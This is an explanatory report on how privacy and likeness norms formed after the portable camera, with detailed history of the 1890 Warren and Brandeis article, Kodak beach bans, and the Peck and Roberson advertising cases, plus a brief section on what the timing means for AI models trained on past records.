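# How privacy and likeness norms formed after photography, photocopying and photo editing, and what this means for AI models

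## What a norm is and how its beginning can be dated

Norms of privacy and likeness are the shared rules about who may take, copy, alter or show a picture of another person, or a paper that belongs to someone else. Many familiar rules formed after new technology upset older expectations. The portable camera, the office photocopier and photo-editing software each made it quick and cheap to do something that had been slow, expensive or impossible, and each time people argued for years about what was acceptable. The most recent case is artificial intelligence (AI) programs that make pictures and recordings of real people.

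This report compares seven episodes from the 1880s to the present: the spread of amateur photography, American lawsuits over the use of people's faces in advertisements, the German law of 1907 that followed a photograph of the dead chancellor Otto von Bismarck, the photocopier, the faking and editing of photographs, the labels that some countries require on retouched photographs of bodies, and AI-made likenesses since 2017. Comparing them requires a definition of a norm and a consistent way to date its beginning.

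### What counts as a norm

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), calls a belief about what other people do an empirical expectation, and a belief about what they think one ought to do a normative expectation. On her account, people who follow a norm prefer to conform on condition that they have both expectations.

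Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but this is a habit rather than a norm because they would continue even if their neighbours stopped. Asking a friend before posting a picture of her is a norm if people ask because they think others ask too and would mind if they didn't ask.

Behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Ik, a people the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine. Hungry hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. An observer would have seen little sharing and might have concluded that the Ik had no rule requiring it, but the hunters went alone because of that rule. Private opinion can also mislead. In one study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A rule can last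 after most people stop believing in it, because each of them thinks the others still do.

Historians can find evidence of a norm in what people say when someone breaks it. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who study how rules spread among governments, defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Finnemore and Sikkink accept that the evidence for a norm is always indirect. Breaches draw disapproval, and people who commit them feel a need to explain themselves. Their example is the United States, which kept land mines in South Korea while other governments were turning against the weapon. American officials justified the mines, which they would have had no reason to do if they had not recognised a norm against them. Similarly, an editor's note defending an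 altered cover photograph is evidence that readers expected an unaltered one.

This method has trouble detecting norms that are already well established. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that once a rule is thoroughly accepted, following it provokes no reaction. People therefore write most about a norm while they are still arguing over it, and less as it becomes accepted.

### Manners, codes, rulings and statutes

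People may mean any of four things by "the rules" on photographs. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) uses "norm" broadly enough to cover all four, since norms in this sense may be explicit or implicit and may or may not have the force of law. But each has to be dated separately, because different people make them and they change at different speeds.

Everyday manners have no author and no official text. People learn them from one another and enforce them with looks, remarks and lost invitations. They are hard to change on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's point that nobody can simply amend a social norm as a legislature amends a law. Manners often lag behind technology. Lake (2019), in *Kodak Camera*, quotes a 1900 *Ladies' Home Journal* article complaining that the etiquette of the "kodaker", the amateur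 with a hand-held camera, "has not kept pace" with the camera, which had been on sale for twelve years.

A professional code is a set of written rules that an occupation adopts for its own members. The oldest familiar example is the promise of secrecy that, as Nissenbaum notes, medical professionals have sworn for centuries. Codes can be precise and quick to write, but they bind only the occupation's members. A newspaper association can forbid its photographers to move a figure in a picture, but the rule doesn't apply to a reader who does the same at home.

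A court decision results from a lawsuit and binds the parties to it. In 1858 a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorised illustrations of a famous actress on her deathbed. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) places this ruling at the start of the legal history of likeness. In the United States and other common-law countries, later judges also generally follow earlier rulings, so a string of rulings becomes a general rule. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of such rules. Its *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977) includes the wrong of appropriation, which means using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit without consent. Appropriation is one of the four wrongs that make up the American right of privacy, which lets people sue over certain intrusions,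 disclosures and uses of their name or picture.

Legislatures can pass statutes before any dispute reaches a judge, and can make distinctions that judges have not made. Under California's *Civil Code section 3344*, anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in advertising without prior consent owes that person the greater of $750 or the actual damages, plus any further profit from the use. The statute exempts uses in news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns.

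Statutes and court rulings on the same subject can differ. In the American Law Institute's summary, appropriation includes uses that bring in no money, but some states have passed statutes that limit it to commercial uses. The same use of a person's face can therefore be lawful in one state and unlawful in another, even though manners in the two states are much the same.

### One snapshot in two places

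Suppose a woman's friend photographs her laughing on a beach and passes the print around at dinner. Months later, a travel agency gets hold of the picture and prints it on a poster. Most people would consider it harmless to share the photo at dinner but an imposition to use it on the poster, though the image is the same.

The picture is a likeness, meaning a recognisable representation of a person made by any technique. A drawing traced from it would be one too. The working test is recognition. Under California's statute, a viewer must reasonably be able to tell with the naked eye that the person in the photograph is the person complaining, and someone who merely happened to be in a crowd does not count as an individual subject. Bariach and colleagues conclude from a survey of court cases that viewers' shared recognition makes something a likeness more than any objective feature does. They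 confine the word to pictures, following a US appeals court that held, in a dispute over an imitation of the singer Bette Midler, that a voice is not a likeness. A wider sense that includes voices suits a history that runs up to cloned speech, and California's statute similarly covers voice by listing it separately.

Secrecy doesn't explain why the poster is worse than the dinner, since the woman had already let a roomful of people see the picture. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, which she developed to deal with surveillance in public places. Under contextual integrity, privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Describing a flow requires five items: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is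 shared. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle, and examples include consent, confidentiality, sale and legal compulsion.

| | Shown at dinner | Printed on the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman on the beach | The woman on the beach |
| Sender | The friend who took the picture | The travel agency |
| Recipient | A few people who know her | Anyone who walks past |
| Kind of information | A record of a holiday | A face that promotes a product |
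| Terms | Trust among friends | Commercial gain, without her consent |

Only the first row is the same in both columns. The person who posts the picture breaks the norms of friendship under which it was first shared, and that counts as a violation on its face.

A theory that condemned every departure from custom would condemn useful changes too, so Nissenbaum next compares the old practice with the new one by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values such as freedom and fairness, and by the purposes of the setting itself. Nissenbaum gives custom the benefit of the doubt, on the ground that it probably reflects a compromise people have already worked out. She acknowledges that customs may survive because they suit the powerful, and hopes that the comparison will expose such cases. Her collaborator Anupam Datta raised another objection, urging a sixth item, how the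 recipient uses the information. The poster supports Datta's point, because advertising is a use and the table can record it only under kind and terms.

Something very like this has happened more than once. In *Mo. Family Holiday Photo Lands In Czech Ad*, CBS News reported that Danielle Smith of Missouri had sent a family Christmas photograph to relatives and friends and put it online. A college friend then saw it, life-size, in a Prague shop window, advertising grocery deliveries. Smith's husband felt flattered. She found it "creepy", though she agreed that the advertisement itself was benign. The shopkeeper said he had taken the image from the internet and thought it was computer-generated. When he learned otherwise, he apologized and began to remove it. Good manners were enough to settle the matter without a court, even though husband and wife reacted differently.

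In a harder case, from 2007, a youth counsellor photographed Alison Chang, aged 16, at a church car wash in Texas and posted the picture on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Virgin Mobile's Australian company put it on a bus-stop advertisement under the line "Dump your pen friend". CBS News reported in *Teen Finds Her Flickr Image On Bus Stop Ad* that the counsellor had chosen a licence that let others reuse the photograph, even commercially, if they credited him, and that the company relied on this licence. But the licence covered only copyright, which belongs to the photographer, and Chang had not agreed to anything. Her family sued, and Flickr users argued in public about whether the advertisement was appropriate. According to the case summary by Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licence, a federal court dismissed the suit in January 2009 because it lacked jurisdiction over the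 company, so it never decided whether the use was lawful.

### Six dates for every case

Since manners, codes, rulings and statutes arrive separately, no single year marks the birth of a norm. Six dates give a fuller picture:

1. The technique existed: somebody had publicly shown that it worked.
2. Ordinary people could use it, without special training and at a price many could pay.
3. The first public complaint appeared in print, in court or in a legislature.
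4. An organisation adopted the first written rule, such as a professional code or a company policy.
5. A court or legislature made the first binding law, in a named country.
6. The norm won wide acceptance.

The first two dates concern the machine, and the other four concern the response to it. Some are more certain than others. A statute has an exact date, but a "first" complaint is only the earliest found so far, so the true date may be earlier.

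Wide acceptance is the least certain of the six. Finnemore and Sikkink can measure it because they study governments, which are few and sign documents. They describe a life cycle in which campaigners first persuade a handful of states. A tipping point follows, seldom before about a third of all states have joined, and the rest then join quickly. Twenty states adopted votes for women in the more than eighty years between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight others did so in the next twenty years. Nobody keeps such a tally for manners, so the evidence is surveys, the excuses of rule-breakers and the point at which people stop arguing. This evidence usually gives a span of years, and sometimes no date at all, since many norms never reach the tipping point.

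The dates also do not always follow the order of the list. The campaign for women's votes reached its tipping point before any international body wrote the rule down. Law can also come first, as it did in the French case of the actress, thirty years before the amateur camera.

### When photography began

The choice between the first and second dates can change the answer by half a century. In photography, even the first date is open to argument. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Daguerre (1787–1851) and the Invention of Photography* credits Nicéphore Niépce with primitive results as early as 1826. His partner Louis Daguerre showed finished pictures to the French Academy of Sciences on 7 January 1839 and had the process explained step by step on 19 August. The usual choice is 1839 because others could repeat the process from then on.

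For nearly fifty years afterwards, photography belonged almost entirely to professionals, the curator Todd Gustavson writes in *Celebrating 'Snapshots'*. The Kodak, a box camera sold already loaded with film, reached the public in September 1888. Kodak's company history instead credits the one-dollar Brownie of 1900 with making photography affordable for consumers. But the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Kodak and the Rise of Amateur Photography* cites an estimate that amateurs already had more than 1.5 million roll-film cameras by 1898, which favours 1888.

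Three legal landmarks show how much the choice of starting point matters: the French ruling of 1858, the 1890 article in which the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a right to privacy, and the New York law of 1903, which according to *Rights of Publicity* was the first American statute of its kind.

| Count from | French ruling, 1858 | Privacy article, 1890 | New York statute, 1903 |
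|---|---|---|---|
| First results, 1826 | 32 years | 64 years | 77 years |
| Public announcement, 1839 | 19 years | 51 years | 64 years |
| Kodak, 1888 | 30 years before | 2 years | 15 years |
| Brownie, 1900 | 42 years before | 10 years before | 3 years |

American law looks very slow to respond to photography if we count from 1839, when the daguerreotype was announced, but much faster if we count from 1888, when the first Kodak camera went on sale. The argument for a new right came almost immediately after the Kodak, and a statute followed within a generation. Both counts are correct, and the better one depends on what people were objecting to.

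Early photography needed stillness and good light, which, as Lake explains, generally meant a studio. Ordinary people sat for photographs long before they took them, and by 1850 Americans were spending between eight and twelve million dollars a year on portraits. Sitters knew they were being photographed because they had to hold still for a professional. Complaints about being photographed unawares could hardly become common until cameras were small and quick, so 1888 is a fairer starting date for them. Complaints about who copied or sold a portrait, or what else happened to it afterwards, were possible from 1839 and should be dated from then.

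### Why the dates matter for AI models

An AI model learns mostly from material that people produced before its training cut-off, the date when its main training material ends. It learns about norms from the same record of complaints, excuses and rules that a historian uses, and that record is much longer for newspaper photographs than for generated faces. Bariach and colleagues point out that a model trained on enough pictures of one person can produce new ones without that person's permission, and most of the older written record contains no discussion of this. If norms usually settle within a few years of a technique reaching ordinary people, a model's knowledge of them may be only slightly out of date, but if they take half a century, people will be using these models for a long time before there is a settled rule for any model to learn.

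## The portable camera and the 1890 argument for a right to privacy

George Eastman's Kodak of 1888 let people take photographs without a professional photographer or a studio sitting. The first model came with a roll of flexible film long enough for 100 pictures, according to Luminous-Lint's *Beach photographer*, an entry on a photographic history site. When the roll ran out, the owner posted the camera to the factory, where workers developed the film, made the prints and put in a new roll. Eastman's advertisements promised, "You press the button, we do the rest."

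The change was most obvious at the seaside. Beach photographers had worked there for years, selling cheap souvenir portraits that customers asked for, waited for and took home. A Kodak owner could photograph people on the same beach who had not asked for a picture, and keep the prints.

The Kodak was still uncommon in 1890. The first model cost $25, more than $700 in today's money, which put it beyond many buyers. PetaPixel's *How the Kodak Brownie Changed Privacy Rights Forever* (2021) suggests that reporters bought many of the early cameras, and that wealthy people complained loudest because reporters pursued them. Sales figures vary. Buyers had taken more than 100,000 Kodaks by 1896, according to History News Network, and 1.2 million by 1905, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*. Those totals are hard to reconcile with the estimate that amateurs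 had 1.5 million roll-film cameras by 1898, unless other makers sold most of them. Smithsonian magazine's claim that nearly a third of Americans had taken up photography by 1905 is even harder to believe, since a third of even the 1890 population of 63 million would mean more than seventeen photographers for each Kodak sold.

### Kodak fiends and beach bans

By 1889 people were complaining about portable cameras. That year the *New York Times* warned that if a young lady refused a man's request for a picture, he might try to catch her off guard "just out of spite". History News Network reports that advertisements compared photography to hunting and often showed men taking "shots" of women who didn't know it. The keenest users became known as "Kodak fiends". Boing Boing's *Cameraphone hysteria recapitulates portable camera hysteria of 1888* (2004) quotes a history by the American broadcaster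 PBS that describes the "camera fiend" prowling beach resorts, waiting for women to bathe. The *Hartford Courant* warned that the "sedate citizen" could no longer safely indulge in "hilariousness".

Newspapers told readers to "beware the Kodak" and called cameras "deadly weapons", but their editors also wanted pictures. Halftone printing, which let presses reproduce photographs in quantity, had matured at about the same time. According to Smithsonian magazine, editors paid twice as much for a photograph taken without a famous person noticing as for one taken with consent in a studio.

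The earliest written rules on cameras came from people who controlled particular places. One resort posted a notice forbidding Kodaks on the beach, and for a time visitors could not take them into the Washington Monument. The best-dated case is Asbury Park, a resort in New Jersey. American Journal of Photography's *No Kodaks There* (1891) reprinted a dispatch of 27 July that year, which reported that the town's founder had banned Kodaks from the beach and ordered the police to arrest anyone taking snapshots. According to the dispatch, many young women had stopped bathing in the surf because they feared their pictures would end up in a stranger's album, and women greeted the ban with "shrieks of joy".

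Asbury Park had a written rule within three years of the Kodak's arrival. The report is good evidence of the feeling behind it, since women had changed their behaviour before anyone protected them. Other resorts did the same as Asbury Park. The George Eastman Museum holds a clipping from about 1894 catalogued as *Article regarding Kodak photography being forbidden at beach*. But these rules applied only within the resorts, and on an ordinary street people had to rely on manners and sometimes on force. Reginald Vanderbilt, of the wealthy New York family, horsewhipped a man he accused of photographing him without permission.

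### What the existing law already covered

In *The Right to Privacy*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* on 15 December 1890, Warren and Brandeis asked whether American law already contained a principle that could protect people from unwanted publicity. They had a practical reason to look for an existing principle instead of proposing a new one, since common-law judges can apply an existing one to new facts without waiting for a legislature.

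They began with libel law, which protected a person's reputation against damaging statements in print. To be libellous, a publication had to expose its subject to hatred, ridicule or contempt, so someone who felt humiliated but had lost no reputation had no case. The subject of a true report could not win either, because truth was a defence.

*The Invention of the Right to Privacy* (Glancy, 1979) describes how prosecutors early in the nineteenth century could charge a newspaper with criminal libel even if its story was true, on the theory that the offence was provoking violence. The novelist James Fenimore Cooper used this law against newspapers in the 1830s and 1840s. As late as 1869, a judge named Jameson wrote that a secretly taken photograph that made its subject look ridiculous and was published maliciously would doubtless be a libel in every state. But one state after another then accepted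 truth as a defence, and by 1890 people had no remedy for a hurtful but accurate publication, such as an unaltered snapshot.

Contract law offered more protection. In the English case *Pollard v Photographic Company* (1888), a woman had paid a studio to take her portrait and then found the photographer exhibiting it and selling copies. Their agreement did not expressly forbid this, but Mr Justice North granted an injunction, a court order to stop. He reasoned that a customer who sits for a negative gives the photographer the power to print any number of copies, but only so that the photographer can supply the customer. The contract therefore included an implied promise not to make copies for any other purpose. He also found a breach of confidence, comparing the photographer to a clerk who discloses his employer's accounts.

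During the argument North asked the woman's lawyer whether someone who had taken the negative "on the sly" would be free to exhibit copies. The lawyer conceded the point, because in that case there would be "no trust or consideration to support a contract". (Consideration is whatever each side gives in exchange for the other's promise.)

Warren and Brandeis built the central step of their argument on this gap. They wrote that when a judge reads an unspoken promise into a contract, the judge is declaring that public morality demands the rule. This does no harm when there is a contract to read the promise into. As long as a portrait generally required a sitting, a prudent person had enough protection, since whoever held the negative had dealt with the sitter. But the "latest advances in photographic art have rendered it possible to take pictures surreptitiously", and a stranger with a camera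 has made no promise to the person photographed and received no confidence from them. The law therefore needed a tort, a wrong that a person can commit against anyone, with or without an agreement between them.

"The Right to Privacy" cited a case from the summer of 1890. Marion Manola, an actress, alleged that while she was performing in tights at the Broadway Theatre in New York, her company's manager and a photographer took her picture with a flash from one of the boxes. She asked a court to stop them from using it. The court issued a temporary order, and nobody came to court to oppose making it permanent, so no judge had to explain what right she was asserting.

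### From the royal etchings to an "inviolate personality"

The law of literary property looked more promising than contract because it already bound strangers. Under the common law, the author of an unpublished letter or diary could forbid anyone to publish it. This right covered a casual note as fully as a great poem. It was separate from copyright, a statutory right that gives authors the profits of a work after publication.

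Judges called this a right of property. Warren and Brandeis argued that property couldn't explain the judges' decisions, and their chief evidence was *Prince Albert v Strange*, an English case of 1849. Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made etchings for their own pleasure. Strange planned to publish a catalogue describing them, and the court barred him from publishing either the descriptions or copies of the etchings.

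Copyright in a set of pictures would not prevent anyone from listing or describing them, so the court was protecting something more than the pictures. Warren and Brandeis gave a more everyday example. If a man's diary mentions that he and his wife ate dinner apart one evening, nobody who gets hold of the diary may publish the entry, or even the fact it records. Since the sentence has no literary value worth protecting, they concluded that the law protects the "domestic occurrence" itself.

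The judges' words gave Warren and Brandeis some support. Lord Cottenham, who heard the appeal, said that "privacy is the right invaded", and the lower court judge had written of "sordid spying into the privacy of domestic life". But Cottenham also found that Strange must have obtained the etchings through a breach of trust, confidence or contract, and he held that this alone justified the order. Warren and Brandeis acknowledged this narrower ground, but argued that a right which courts had based on property in one case, contract in another and confidence in a third must rest on something common to all of them. They called this common basis the principle "of an inviolate personality", and treated it as one part of a broader right "to be let alone", a phrase they credited to the judge Thomas Cooley.

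Warren and Brandeis then argued that if the law protects thoughts and feelings a person has written down, it should also protect those expressed in conduct, conversation or facial expression. An opponent might reply that writing a diary takes deliberate work, whereas a facial expression is often involuntary. They answered that the courts had already refused to make protection depend on effort, since a hasty letter received as much protection as a polished essay. This answer is reasonable for letters but less convincing for faces, because a letter stays private until its writer shows it to someone, while a person walking down a street is already showing her face to everyone there.

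### Limits and remedies

Warren and Brandeis took most of their limits from libel and literary property. They proposed six:

1. The right would not prevent publication of matters of public or general interest. A newspaper could not report that a "modest and retiring" person had a speech impediment or couldn't spell, but it could say so of a candidate for Congress.
2. It would not cover statements that libel law already privileged, such as those made in courts and legislatures.
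3. Spoken gossip would probably bring no remedy unless it caused some special damage.
4. The right would end once people published the facts themselves or consented to publication. Showing something to a limited circle would not count as publishing it.
5. Truth would be no defence.
6. Nor would the absence of malice, because a person can invade someone's privacy with no ill will at all.

The fourth limit fits the beach photograph passed around at dinner, and the fifth closes the gap that libel had left.

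Warren and Brandeis wanted damages in all cases, including compensation for hurt feelings alone, and injunctions in "perhaps a very limited class of cases". They also thought criminal penalties desirable, but only a legislature could create those. In a footnote they printed a draft bill by a Boston lawyer, William H. Dunbar, which would have allowed up to five years in prison for a publisher who printed a statement about someone's private life after a written request not to. They could also point to a French law of 1868, which set a fine of 500 francs for publishing a fact of private life in a periodical and allowed a prosecution only if the person concerned complained.

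### Did the camera prompt the article?

In their 1890 article, Warren and Brandeis named "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" together as invaders of domestic life. This gives some support to popular accounts, which often trace the article directly to the Kodak of 1888. But they never mentioned the Kodak, and their angriest passage was about newspaper gossip, which they said had become a trade. They called the right to prevent the public circulation of one's portrait the "simplest case", and thought protection from press discussion of private affairs "more important and far-reaching". They also wrote that people had already felt "for years" that the law should do something about unauthorised portraits, and the oldest source they cited for this was Jameson's article of 1869.

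Glancy agrees that the press was Warren and Brandeis's main target, and finds that many others shared their complaint. Five months before their article, the editor E. L. Godkin called gossip "a marketable commodity" in an essay on privacy in *Scribner's Magazine*. The only real remedy he could think of was for society to discredit editors who intruded. Warren and Brandeis proposed lawsuits instead, though they also hoped to change manners. Later that December, Brandeis wrote to his future wife, Alice Goldmark, that they wanted to make people "ashamed of the pleasure they take in subjecting themselves to such invasions".

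Their private motives are harder to establish. Warren's anger at newspaper coverage of his daughter's wedding cannot have been one of them, though law professors long repeated that story and William Prosser popularized it in an influential 1960 article. Warren married Mabel Bayard, a senator's daughter, in 1882 or 1883 (historians differ on the year), and as Colman (2016) points out in *About Ned*, their daughter was six years old in 1890.

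In 1905 Brandeis wrote to Warren that their 1890 article had grown out of Warren's suggestion and his "deep-seated abhorrence of the invasions of social privacy", and Warren agreed. In *What if Samuel D. Warren Hadn't Married a Senator's Daughter?*, Gajda (2007) looked for what Warren might have abhorred in about 60 stories about his family from Boston, New York and Washington newspapers. Some were intrusive reports of family tragedies. Gajda concludes that Warren would not have written the article if he had not married into a political family.

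Colman proposes a different relative, Warren's younger brother Ned. Ned was gay, and in 1890 he leased a large house in Sussex, where he lived among like-minded friends and collected Greek art. In 1885 England had made sexual acts between men a crime even in private, and letters often served as evidence. Colman thinks this would explain why the article dwells on unpublished papers. The theory is possible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Colman presents it as one story among several. Warren and Brandeis also had a simpler reason to dwell on letters, since most of the useful precedents were about them. Gajda's explanation fits the 1905 correspondence better.

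Brandeis may have had his own reasons for writing the article. Glancy suggests that he wanted lively copy for the *Harvard Law Review*, which he had helped to found three years earlier, and publicity for the firm of Warren & Brandeis. He later said that the article was something "I did not volunteer to do". In a 1979 study, James Barron credited Brandeis with most of the drafting, but Colman objects that Barron gave no real explanation for this. Barron also doubted that the article's later influence matched what Warren and Brandeis had intended.

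Lake credits the American right to privacy to women who went to court over the unauthorised use of pictures of their faces and bodies, rather than to Warren and Brandeis. The 1890 article partly supports this, since the people who complained about photographs in its two most relevant cases, Pollard and Manola, were women. Both had sued before Warren and Brandeis published anything on the subject.

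The camera still mattered to the argument. Warren's anger at the newspapers didn't depend on the Kodak, but he and Brandeis needed the example of photographs taken in secret to show why the law of contract and confidence was no longer enough. Any portable camera would have served, and the photographer in Manola's case was a professional with a flashlight.

### Kalven's objections

In 1966 the Chicago law professor Harry Kalven criticized the article in *Privacy in Tort Law*. He argued that privacy was a great value but that trying to protect it through private lawsuits had been a mistake.

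Kalven thought that Warren and Brandeis had chosen their precedents selectively. Courts in 1890 were wary of compensating people for insult or distress, and did so only in scattered situations. To show how easily Warren and Brandeis's method could mislead, he cited an Illinois case of 1872 in which a man had to pay $1,000 for spitting on another in a courtroom. Everyone involved plainly cared about the insult and not the physical contact. By their reasoning, the case would prove that the law recognised a general right not to be insulted, but there was no such right. Kalven added that if the law should compensate this one kind of emotional harm, it was hard to see why it should not compensate every kind that someone inflicts on purpose.

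Warren and Brandeis had a better defence here than he allowed. They had conceded that the common law gave no remedy for mere insult, and nearly all their precedents involved someone publishing or using what another person had kept back. Judges kept stopping this in cases about private letters, lectures, etchings and trade secrets, while changing their account of why. That is reasonable evidence of a principle they had not yet named. As for the wider worry about emotional harm, the legal scholar Edward Bloustein had argued in 1964 that the article protected individual dignity, so a person could be wronged without proving any particular amount of pain. Neither answer fully justifies the step from protecting unpublished letters to protecting people photographed in the street.

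Kalven also found in the article "an air of injured gentility", and he was right about the tone. Warren and Brandeis worried that gossip would fill the minds of "the ignorant and thoughtless", and few readers now would take that as a reason to sue a newspaper. Kalven enjoyed the thought that "so petty a tort" had come from a family's irritation over a wedding, but the wedding never happened, and the family tragedies that Gajda found in the newspapers were serious. He also saw no hint that anyone but a gentleman would use the new remedy, though neither Pollard, who had paid a studio for a portrait, nor Manola, who worked on the stage, fitted that description.

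His objection to vagueness has held up best. Nobody could say exactly which true disclosures were wrongful or how to put a money value on the harm, and the exception for matters of public interest threatened to cover every case. In 1940 a federal appeals court ruled against William Sidis, a former child prodigy who had become a clerk and wanted to remain obscure, in his suit over a detailed profile in the *New Yorker*. The judges held that the public could still take an interest in whether he had fulfilled his early promise. Warren and Brandeis had foreseen part of this difficulty, admitting that their rule would be uncertain and would reach only "the more flagrant breaches of decency and propriety".

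Kalven guessed that people with serious grievances would be too dignified to sue, which would leave the courts to the greedy. His footnote lists examples to the contrary, among them a father who sued over a newspaper photograph of his daughter's body after a car accident, and a husband who sued over pictures of his wife's suicide. Both were the kind of people the remedy was meant for, and both lost because of the public-interest exception.

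He did not extend the attack to the commercial use of a person's name or face, where he thought a right to sue made sense. American courts and legislatures developed this part of privacy law more successfully than any other.

### The stranger in the street

The reform did little to restrain the Kodak fiend. Warren and Brandeis wrote about publishing pictures and hardly at all about taking them, and all six of their limits concern publication. Dunbar's draft bill was narrower still. It covered only printed "statements" and exempted those about "any act done by any person in a public place". A woman whose picture ended up in a stranger's private album, as the bathers at Asbury Park had feared, would have had no claim under the bill and little chance of one under the article.

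American law largely stayed that way. New York's statute of 1903 restricts the use of a person's likeness in advertising and trade. The state's courts still recognise no wider common-law right of privacy, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, a guide for lawyers. The First Amendment, which guarantees free speech and a free press, also strongly protects news photographs. In general, anyone in a public place in the United States may photograph anyone else there.

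In 1902, Judge Alton Parker wrote the decision against Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose face a flour company had put on its posters. Later, while seeking the Democratic nomination for president, he told the Associated Press that he reserved the right to put his hands in his pockets without fear of "some fellow with a camera". Roberson replied in public, "I take this opportunity to remind you that you have no such right." According to Smithsonian magazine, she was correct and still would be today.

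People still disapprove of some pictures that the law permits, and photographers still test how far they can go. Warren and Brandeis thought it settled that nobody could publish even a list of the letters another person had written. Jeff Mermelstein, a street photographer, spent three years discreetly photographing the text messages on strangers' phones around New York City and released the pictures as a book called *#nyc*, as Fordham IPLJ's *When Private Messages Are No Longer Private* (2020) describes. Some of the messages are about sex and sickness.

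## A face on a flour poster and the American law of likeness

American law did little about strangers with snapshot cameras, but it moved fairly quickly against advertisers who used studio portraits. Around 1900, photographs were replacing older kinds of illustration in advertisements. Advertisers wanted women's faces above all, because people associated women with respectability and believed a pretty face could sell anything. According to Smithsonian magazine, commercial modelling and stock photographs did not yet exist, and most people thought it immodest to appear in an advertisement. Advertisers therefore bought portraits from photographers without asking the sitters. The historian Samantha Barbas calls this the crisis of the "circulating portrait".

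Photographers were used to selling pictures of people to strangers. The public collected random portraits from dry goods stores, junk shops, vending machines and cigarette packets. The *Ladies' Home Journal* warned women to be careful about who held their negatives, because they could not know where the pictures would end up.

Elizabeth Peck, a widow, sat for a studio portrait in a small Iowa town in 1904. Her photographer sold the negatives to the makers of Duffy's Pure Malt Whiskey, who avoided liquor taxes by passing it off as medicine. Newspapers across the country then ran advertisements with Peck's face above the name "Mrs. A. Schuman", described as a nurse who had used the whiskey for years and given it to her patients. Peck was not a nurse and never drank alcohol.

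Peck sued the publisher of the *Chicago Sunday Tribune* for libel. The trial judge excluded her evidence and directed a verdict for the newspaper. A federal appeals court agreed, reasoning that there was no general consensus that drinking whiskey was wrong or that being a nurse was discreditable. The US Supreme Court reversed in 1909. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that liability "is not a question of a majority vote". Peck needed to show only that the advertisement would hurt her in the eyes of an important and respectable part of the community. Printing the wrong woman's portrait by mistake would not excuse the newspaper.

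Peck had also complained that the newspaper published her likeness without permission. Holmes declined to decide whether that was a wrong in itself. Libel law would probably not have helped her if the advertisement had shown her face beside a bar of soap with no testimonial. A young woman in Rochester, New York, had already sued over almost exactly that kind of use and lost.

### Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Company

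Abigail Roberson was a 17-year-old orphan when she saw her face on a bag of flour at a neighbour's house (Gandhi, 2026, *A Teen Girl's Stolen Photo Sparked America's First Battle Over Image Rights*). She had sat for photographs at a studio, and understood from her boyfriend that a friend of his meant to use them for a portrait. In a 1967 interview quoted in *The Roberson Privacy Controversy* (Kornstein, 2006), she said she had no idea what would become of it.

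The Franklin Mills company had used the picture on 25,000 posters and magazine advertisements, with the slogan "Flour of the Family". According to Smithsonian magazine, they appeared all over Roberson's hometown, while Barbas, in *From Privacy to Publicity*, describes them on billboards, walls and storefronts throughout the country. Roberson said that neighbours jeered at her and that the shock put her to bed under a doctor's care. She sued the flour company and the Rochester Folding Box Company, which had printed the pictures, for $15,000 and an injunction.

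The companies asked for the case to be dismissed because, even if everything she said was true, they had violated no right recognised by New York law. The trial court sided with Roberson, and so did the first appeal court in 1901. The appeal judges added that if she needed a property right to sue, she had one in her own body.

Lower courts in New York had been moving this way since the 1890 article on the right to privacy. In 1891 a judge stopped a company from advertising a medicine with a physician's unauthorised recommendation. In 1893 another judge stopped a newspaper from printing a person's portrait in a readers' popularity contest. But the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, had never decided whether the right existed. It came close in 1895, when a man objected to a plan to exhibit a statue of his late aunt, a philanthropist, beside one of the suffragist Susan B. Anthony.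 The judges ruled against him because any such right would have died with his aunt.

In June 1902 the Court of Appeals ruled against Roberson by four votes to three. Chief Judge Alton Parker gave several reasons for the majority:

- No English or American court had clearly recognised a right of privacy. The old cases about letters, etchings and portraits rested on property, contract or trust, and no standard writer on the common law mentioned a separate right.
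- Her injury was purely mental.
- Recognising the right would bring a "vast field of litigation".
- Judges would struggle to separate private people from public ones, and might interfere with the press.
- The legislature could change the law if it wished.

Parker worried about how far the principle would reach. He described it as a man's claimed right to go through life "without having his picture published, his business enterprises discussed", or his eccentricities remarked on. He added that other women would have "appreciated the compliment to their beauty".

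Judge John Gray, dissenting, thought Parker was wrong to look for an exact precedent, because courts often had to deal with an old kind of wrong in a new form. Gray accepted that instantaneous photography let people be photographed against their will, and thought nothing could be done about that. But he thought publishing the pictures for gain was different, and could be "more formidable and more painful" than a physical assault.

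Gray compared Roberson's face to an unpublished letter, which the law already protected against strangers. If her face had any value, he wrote, "the value is hers exclusively until the use be granted away to the public". He thought her right would have been conceded if she had sat for the photograph. She had sat for one, but for a studio and not for the flour company, and the old reasoning was hard to apply to a picture that had changed hands.

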